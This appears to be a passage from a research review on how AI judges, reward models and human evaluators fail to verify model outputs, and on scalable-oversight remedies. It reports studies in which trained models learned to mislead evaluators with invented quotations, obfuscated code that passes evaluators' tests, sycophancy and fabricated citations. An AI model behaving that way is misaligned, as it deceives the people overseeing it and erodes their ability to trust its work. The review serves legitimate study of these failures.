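Polling several judges should help if they err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label was treated as the right answer.

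On the main dataset, the panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best judge alone reached 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a developer without trusted labels would not know which judge was best. Of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

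If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the figure above about 2.6.

Some of this agreement may come from the test. People disagreed a lot on a third of the items, and when all nine models share a reading that only a minority of people accept, it counts as a shared error. Kohli adjusted for disagreement among people, but it explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset.

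More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of about 0.2 and were worth 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

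Hossain and colleagues did not establish why. One possible reason is that some of the reference labels were wrong, since accurate judges would all contradict a wrong label and so all appear to err. Adding five small judges to a group of six leading ones raised the group's worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But independent votes help only if the judges are accurate enough. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models on their own. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did best.

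Both studies measured errors shared among judges, not between a judge and a generator. If a generator and its judge shared errors as strongly as Kohli's judges did, φ in the 70% example would be 0.39 and about 77% of approved answers would be right.

### Better generators are harder to judge

As a generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without reference solutions. The fall in rejected mistakes mentioned earlier came from one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on mathematics problems. It rejected 68% of the mistakes made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, a smaller but newer model than the judge.

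Weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to see. Stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. A judge that rejects 17% of wrong answers has a $J$ of at most 0.17, even if it accepts every right one. If the generator is right 80% of the time, at most 83% of the answers that such a judge accepts will be right.

Judges also rejected more right answers as the problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one set of figures from this study, judges rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When their own solution was wrong, they rejected right answers that disagreed with it, and on hard problems 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. These judges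 therefore made little use of the fact that checking an answer can be easier than solving the problem. Stronger judges were hardly more accurate on hard problems, and on mathematics their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

Filtering helped most when the generator was fairly weak. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. With the strongest generators, filtering with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B, because neither judge caught many of the mistakes.

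### Training on the generator's own majority vote

A generator can also act as its own judge, without trusted labels. It answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen3 model this way on 17,000 mathematics problems.

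At first it matched or slightly outperformed a model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy on test problems fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the settings of this method and of four others that reward the model's confidence, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

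They also prove what the reward does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty, measured from the generator as it stands at the start of each round. If the generator fully optimises the reward in that round, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not it is right. Real training takes smaller steps, but the majority answer's probability still approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely.

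If every question behaved like this, the generator would end up right on the questions where its first majority answer was right and wrong on the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73% of those in the harder AIME 2024. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, which explains the early gains but not why accuracy later falls so far. The proof treats each question separately, so the likely cause of the fall is that training on one question changes the answers to others. Rewarding agreement is also an exploitable error, because a generator that gives the same answer every time always agrees with itself.

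The share of correct rewards can make the method look better than it is. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a generator attempts a question twelve times and gives ten different wrong answers, one of them three times. The repeated answer becomes the majority label, which is wrong, but the other nine attempts correctly receive no reward. The three matching attempts are rewarded, and training makes their wrong answer more common. As the attempts converge on that answer, the share of correct rewards falls. In one run, it fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps.

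The confidence-based rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output favoured very short answers, since each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per token favoured repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting deteriorated more slowly than these methods, perhaps because it compares only final answers.

Training a model on its own majority votes can improve its accuracy on small sets of questions without causing it to collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after this training, although those problems may have been in its original training data. In another study, average accuracy stayed level or rose even though, across three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. They had become more consistent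 on problems they could already solve some of the time.

### How much outside judgement training needs

A separate judge might share fewer of the generator's mistakes. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues mentioned earlier, judges with 81% accuracy or less did harm, and those with 92% or more helped. Their benchmark, *VerifyBench* (2025), gives the judge a reference answer to compare with. Larger models scored above 90% on it, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 61.0%. The best score on a harder version was 72.4%.

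These figures do not give a general threshold, because the same accuracy can correspond to very different values of $J$. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 81%, but its $J$ is −0.1, so training would make the generator worse. If a judge with the same accuracy were equally likely to err on right and wrong answers, $J$ would be 0.62 and the generator should improve.

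A judge can also become less accurate during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a generator was trained on medical questions, with its answers graded against a written list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But judges who did not use the list preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, so the list was probably missing something important.

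A little outside checking can make up for much of what self-grading lacks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, the majority answer had to pass a proof check in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. Across three models and nine benchmarks, this worked nearly as well as training on true answers. One model averaged 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with true answers. In another study, the developers obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they selected those problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random.

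The outside check does not have to be very accurate. A third team used a tool-assisted checker whose approvals were right 25% to 39% of the time. When the team used its verdicts to give some votes extra weight, training beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verdicts to discard answers made results worse. The checker's approvals could still be informative because, on hard problems, fewer than 25% of all answers may be right. Discarding every answer it rejected would also have removed right answers, whereas weighting allowed the other votes to outweigh its verdict.

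Other techniques stabilise self-training without any outside information. They delay the collapse, but cannot correct an answer that the generator consistently gets wrong.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

Sometimes the generator already has the knowledge that the evaluator lacks. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than those labels. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 consistently outperformed the weaker model, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when an extra term in the training objective favoured its own confident answers. It still did worse than when it was trained on correct labels.

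This can work because the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is wrong at random 30% of the time. A strong model that already understands reviews can learn to label them by their actual sentiment, because that rule fits most of the labels and no simple rule fits the mistakes. But if the weak model always labels sarcastic praise as positive, the strong model can learn that rule too. The better it recognises sarcasm, the more faithfully it then reproduces the mistake. The extra confidence term helps only if the strong model's initial prediction is right.

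GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like these. A model may have no such training data for work that no person can do, so the result is weaker evidence about that kind of work.

A small experiment by He and colleagues shows how a model can improve even when it learns from wrong answers. They trained a model on one problem at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of 25 problems, the model only became more certain of its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They then trained it on each of six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and tested it on two others. It went from wrong to right on both. Confidence was a good guide to the right answer on those two problems, so making the model more certain overall was likely to help. On problems where the model is confidently wrong, the same training should make it worse.

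### Graders trained on easy problems

Developers can often get correct labels for easy problems but not for hard ones. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training a model on the easy problems and relying on it for the hard ones. In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained graders on easier competition mathematics and found that they could rank solutions to harder problems well enough to improve a generator's results. A grader can succeed if the hard problems consist of more steps of a familiar kind, since it can check each step as before. It is likely to fail if a hard problem needs an idea that never came up in the easy ones.

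Later experiments show that graders lose accuracy when they judge answers from newer models than those they were trained on. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to judge pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The training answers came from older models that solved between 17% and 26% of the problems, and the judges were then tested on answers from newer models that solved between 42% and 50%. All three judges did worse on the newer answers, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points, with each of three training methods.

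Their training labels were all correct, so accuracy fell because the answers changed. Training on the newer generators' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. This fix is practical, but it requires trusted labels for the new answers, which a developer may not have.

Singh and colleagues also found that every judge did somewhat worse on questions it had not been trained on, even when they came from the same collection. A developer who trains a judge on easy problems and uses it on hard ones would need it to generalize further than this. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges with no special training, which rejected many correct answers to hard problems. A generator trained with such a judge would get little reward for solving those problems.

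### Combining weak graders

Weaver (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) combines many weak graders into a stronger one. It gives more weight to the more accurate graders, and it needs few trusted labels because it estimates their accuracy largely from how they agree with one another.

Agreement can reveal accuracy if the graders err independently. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and two graders are each right 80% of the time on both kinds. They agree on 68% of answers (0.8² + 0.2²). With three graders there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. If $c_{12}$ is the rate at which graders 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree, and similarly for the other pairs, the accuracy of grader 1 is

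$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}\right)$$

In the example every $c$ is 0.36, and the formula correctly gives 80%.

Now suppose that three graders are each right 70% of the time, but two of them always make the same mistakes while the third errs independently. The first two agree on every answer, and each agrees with the third on 58%. The formula then gives the identical pair an accuracy of 100% and the third grader 58%. A system that weighted the graders by these estimates would almost ignore the third. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement therefore have to allow for shared errors or check the estimates against trusted labels.

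Trusted labels do little to help a panel whose members nearly all share the same errors. Kohli tested established methods of weighting judges, including some that used the right answers. They recovered at most 11% of the difference between the real panel and an independent one, because the votes did not contain the information needed to recover the rest.

Better results are possible when only some judges share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues tested one rule that discounts agreement among judges who often err together, and another that counts only support from outside a group with a known bias. Each worked best on the pattern of errors it was designed for. They then chose among four rules for each of eight datasets of factual claims, using 100 labelled examples per dataset, and ended up with plain majority voting every time. Gupta and Joshi report that a different method of allowing for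 shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks and withstood two known tricks. Nobody had tested either this method or Kohli's weightings as a reward during reinforcement learning.

### Training a grader with the solution in view

A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution on its own can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used this to train a model to grade solutions. One copy of the model sees the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback. A second copy sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to give the same response, so after training it can grade without reference solutions.

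They tested the trained grader in a loop where the generator writes a solution, the grader accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy reached 20.6% with an untrained grader of the same size and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems that Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5% with the trained grader, up to twice as much as with the untrained one. The gain was larger on the hardest science questions, from 2.1% with the untrained grader to 21.0% with the trained one.

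A smaller grader could supervise the larger generator. A grader with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4% on the same mathematics problems, a point below the grader with 8 billion. A grader with 1.7 billion reached 21.7%, about as good as the untrained 8-billion model. Without the special training, neither small grader did better than the generator judging itself.

Training the grader to copy feedback that the informed version had written gave no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan think the grader made mistakes once its own wording differed from the examples. The grader did improve when it wrote its own feedback and the training corrected it, word by word, towards what the informed version would have written. Rewarding the grader only for correct verdicts helped only a little, because a verdict does not show it where the flaw is.

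They also trained a generator inside the loop, after further ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping it. After training with the grader's feedback, its first-attempt accuracy on the easier of the two sets of mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, with no grader present at the test. But the reward still came from comparing the final answer with the true one, so a mistaken approval by the grader could end the loop too early but could not earn the generator a reward.

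Most of the improvement in the generator's first attempts came from practice at revising its work under a trustworthy reward, not from the trained grader. Across both sets of problems, these attempts were right 23.7% of the time before this stage, 29.8% after practice with the generator's own feedback and 31.2% after practice with the trained grader's. The trained grader made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without.

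The method requires reference solutions to train the grader and true answers to train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan removed test problems that closely resembled the training problems, but the two sets came from the same collections. A kind of task that nobody can solve would have no reference solutions to train on, and the developer would have to hope that a grader trained on solved problems still recognised mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

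## Experiments with human evaluators working unaided

People paid to judge a model's answers rarely have an answer key, and often have only minutes per answer and no critic to help them. Training a generator on their approval could make it more accurate, or only better at seeming accurate. To tell which, an experimenter again needs questions with known answers, and also evaluators who don't have enough time to work those answers out.

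### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A DeepSeek model of the same size wrote the programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

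For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages. The *general* one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts and vote for one. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so in training any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests earned the reward. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. The correlation between full correctness and people's verdicts was only 0.49.

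Human evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from both before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already rejected applicants who were careless or agreed with everything.

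| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, gives the change as −1.8 points for the general reward model. The last column of the table covers only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase.

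The readers were not good evaluators to begin with. Because the generator was right about half the time, $J$, the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones, is roughly one minus twice the error rate. With the general reward model, $J$ fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. With the task-specific one, it fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, so readers approved wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. At that point, further training on their verdicts would have made the generator less accurate.

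The evaluators kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant.

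As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true reward. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. Errors in the training reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have made the outputs misleading.

### What the generators learned to do

Before training, the evidence that the reading model invented was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model invented convincing quotations, including some full of economic statistics that supported a wrong answer about open-access journals. One evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also quoted real sentences selectively, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up in the passage.

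Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. An untrained model might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject the answer. After training, a bad argument was more likely to contain a subtle mistake about cause and effect, which is harder to notice. Model judges have the same difficulty with arguments from stronger generators.

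Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.1%, but the evaluator recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong. That program was clearly structured, so the evaluator noticed a missing condition. The trained model's program was so tangled that the evaluator gave up reading it and relied on three tests, all of which it passed.

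The trained model's faulty programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The model could learn to write such programs without knowing anything about people, because it earned its reward by passing two easy tests and people also write easy tests.

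Wen and colleagues tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activations. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

### The re-examination

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result came from errors in the experiment. They had meant to build on the study, and first reran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained generator chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model it started from already chose B 88.5% of the time.

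Chandna and colleagues found that both the generator and the reward model lacked information. The reward model saw the question, the options and the generator's argument, but never the story. They say the original paper does not mention this, though an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. The code also cut the generator's copy of the story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the full ones and judged that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the generator has to guess and the reward model cannot check the guess, the reward can depend only on how the argument sounds.

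Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They switched to Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in texts that long, and changed the prompts so the generator reasoned before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy. The original decline seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

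Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking disappeared in this run, meaning that accuracy no longer fell. But correctness stayed about the same both in this run and in the original study, which found that people's approval rose anyway. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people still found the arguments more convincing after training.

They did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task either. A single run on the full stories occupied eight large processors for about three days. They found milder flaws in the code for the programming task. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

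The original team replied that the limited information was part of the design. People in a hurry cannot check every answer against a long text, so the team used a reward model without access to the text to stand in for them. The team had not prompted the generator to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that many developers have to shorten their inputs, even if the largest companies do not.

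This is a reasonable defence of a weak reward model, though the readers in the study had three minutes with the story and the reward model had no access to it. It does not explain why the generator should be unable to read the story, since an evaluator's haste does not prevent a generator from learning the right answer. The reply describes a well-informed generator facing a poorly informed evaluator, and neither team has tested that setup. Chandna and colleagues either restored the story to both models or withheld it from both.

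The original study still supports a narrower claim than its title. When training cannot reward correctness, a generator can learn to persuade, and the persuasion it learns against a reward model also works on people who have the evidence. The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The rerun suggests that when both models have the facts, being right can be the easier way to earn the reward, but it tested only one reward model on one task, and no person judged the outputs. The original study's programming result still largely holds.

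*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that approval can rise along with misleading language. After RLHF, the share of responses with the evaluator's top rating rose to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Agreement

A generator can exploit only the preferences that evaluators have. Evaluators may, for example, prefer answers that agree with the user. A model that gives such answers when it shouldn't is called *sycophantic*.

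In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and more truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

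Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of human choices. They used a model to label the claims and score how much each answer validated the user. In tests, the model matched people's judgements about 92% of the time. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less validating answer from the share in which people preferred the more validating one.

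The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and for valid factual claims it was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. These results support a weaker claim than the usual one that people simply reward flattery.

The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For the same kind of claim, the difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, so they may be defending their own opinions, although the three datasets also differ in other ways. The general reward model in the reading experiment was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Bhattacharjee and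 colleagues add that even from data in which agreement is mostly deserved, a model could learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

People may also approve a sycophantic answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong, even if they don't share the user's opinion. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why, and one that supported it persuasively. The persuasive answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconceptions were harder.

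The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, had the same weakness. It preferred the persuasive falsehood 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues also used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers it picked were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a grader that always preferred the truth. So the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

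The effect of training was less clear. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand. Using the same reward model to select answers from an ordinary model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured.

People may also like being comforted. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that the preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

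### Confidence

An answer's tone can affect whether people notice its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared how many errors crowdworkers and more expert annotators found. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer. The unassertive answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. A model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments would have learned to write more assertively.

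*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were and how certain the model was internally, so a reader could infer almost nothing about the model's certainty from its tone.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured how much information people lose in this way. For one of the models tested, internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, that figure rose to 69%. Some of the evaluators' weakness therefore came from the model's explanations, which a developer could correct without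 finding better evaluators.

Citations are another sign of reliability that few evaluators check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes training on preferences. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, and a simple grader that judged only surface features of the citations preferred their output 86% of the time because it contained more citations. We would expect these results if training rewarded the appearance of evidence, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward or use human raters. He notes that the models may have been following the instruction to cite something.

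### Length and formatting

People often prefer the longer of two answers, though how often depends on the language and on what they are asked to judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, people favoured length most in Hindi, where they judged the longer answer more relevant 85.6% of the time. A longer answer can be more relevant because it covers more, so showing that length itself misleads people would require adding words without adding content.

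Careless labeling can strengthen a reward model's preference for longer responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the choices at random. Reversing half of them removed all information about quality, yet the correlation between the models' scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model may rely on whatever is easy to measure when the labels contain little information about quality.

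There is less evidence that formatting sways people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the version with markdown (such as headings and bullet points) 57% of the time. With only 60 verdicts, that is compatible with no preference. Four of the five model judges preferred markdown more often than the annotators did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. Model judges also favoured length more than people did in some cases and less in others, so replacing people with models changes these biases without reliably removing them.

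### Disagreement and missed errors

Careful people often disagree even about ordinary chat answers. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers labelled the same 200 comparisons and agreed on 78%. Wu's 50 online participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers who built that dataset had agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and argues that people often have no real preference between routine answers.

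Wu also tested whether people remember what they chose. Each participant picked the better of two answers and then explained the choice on a new page. In four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the rejected answer with reasons taken from its text. One participant had chosen a broadly sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, even though it called Lucifer a planet.

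Real labelling systems do not swap people's answers, so the result is not an error rate. The participants also could not see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations. The experiment still suggests that asking evaluators to justify their verdicts is a weak check, because people can give fluent reasons for a verdict they never reached.

The comparisons people are least certain about may matter most. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were furthest apart in score, the reward model kept most of its signal, but reversing the 30% where they were closest nearly destroyed it. An overall agreement rate would not distinguish between these cases, and evaluators are likely to face more close calls when the work is difficult.

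The programming study gives some idea of how often people make mistakes when checking difficult work. The evaluators were experienced Python programmers who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Before the model was trained against an evaluator, they misjudged 31.3% of its programs and approved 29.6% of the incorrect ones in the set used for comparison. They were students checking solutions to competition problems, so their error rate may not apply to a mathematician checking a proof or a doctor checking a diagnosis. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain with specialists who had a day for each program.

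## Trials of assisted evaluation: critiques, debate and recursive help

Suppose an assistant had told one of the students checking competition programs that a program fails when its input list is empty. The student could have confirmed this with a single test, without understanding the rest of the program. Methods of this kind, called *scalable oversight*, replace a judgement the evaluator cannot make reliably with smaller ones the evaluator can. The assistant is usually another model, so the evaluator may also repeat that model's mistakes.

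### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that learns to write fantasy novels. With ordinary reward modelling, somebody would have to read and compare whole novels. At ten hours per novel, 1,000 comparisons would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time reading. Recursive reward modelling would go like this instead:

1. The developer divides the judgement of a novel into parts, such as plot, characters, prose and spelling.
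2. The developer trains an assistant for each part with ordinary reward modelling. One assistant summarises the plot, for example, and the user judges its summaries. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves.
3. The novelist model writes several drafts. The assistants report on each one, and the user judges the drafts with the help of the reports.
4. A reward model learns to predict the user's judgements, and the novelist model trains on its scores.
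5. The trained models help the user to judge the next, harder kind of work.

Judging a plot summary of a whole novel can be difficult because the evaluator has to read the novel to check it. A developer could train the model to summarise single chapters and then have it combine the summaries, but everyone might then miss a contradiction between two chapters.

The list of parts must also be complete. If no assistant checks originality, the novelist model can copy old plots without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose the list and another could point out what is missing.

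These trials do not show whether errors grow from one generation of models to the next. If each generation kept 95% of the accuracy of the one before, about 60% of the original accuracy would remain after ten generations. Training assistants to look for mistakes made by earlier generations might reverse the decline, unless the assistants make the same mistakes. The user also has to trust the assistants with more of the evaluation at each step.

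### Critiques that help people find flaws

The simplest assistant is a critic, which points out possible flaws for the evaluator to confirm. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques by imitating human ones. They asked hired labellers to find as many flaws as possible in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some labellers worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

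The most informative summaries were those in which a person had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. The same person later checked which flaws the labellers had found. Labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The people who planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted labellers' objections valid, against 73% without assistance, so the assisted labellers were not accepting everything the critic wrote. The number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

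With critiques, labellers also judged the model's own summaries more harshly. The share they found fault with rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions.

Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, so help could improve their judgements less than it could on work that people cannot judge at all. Saunders and colleagues did not train a generator on the assisted verdicts.

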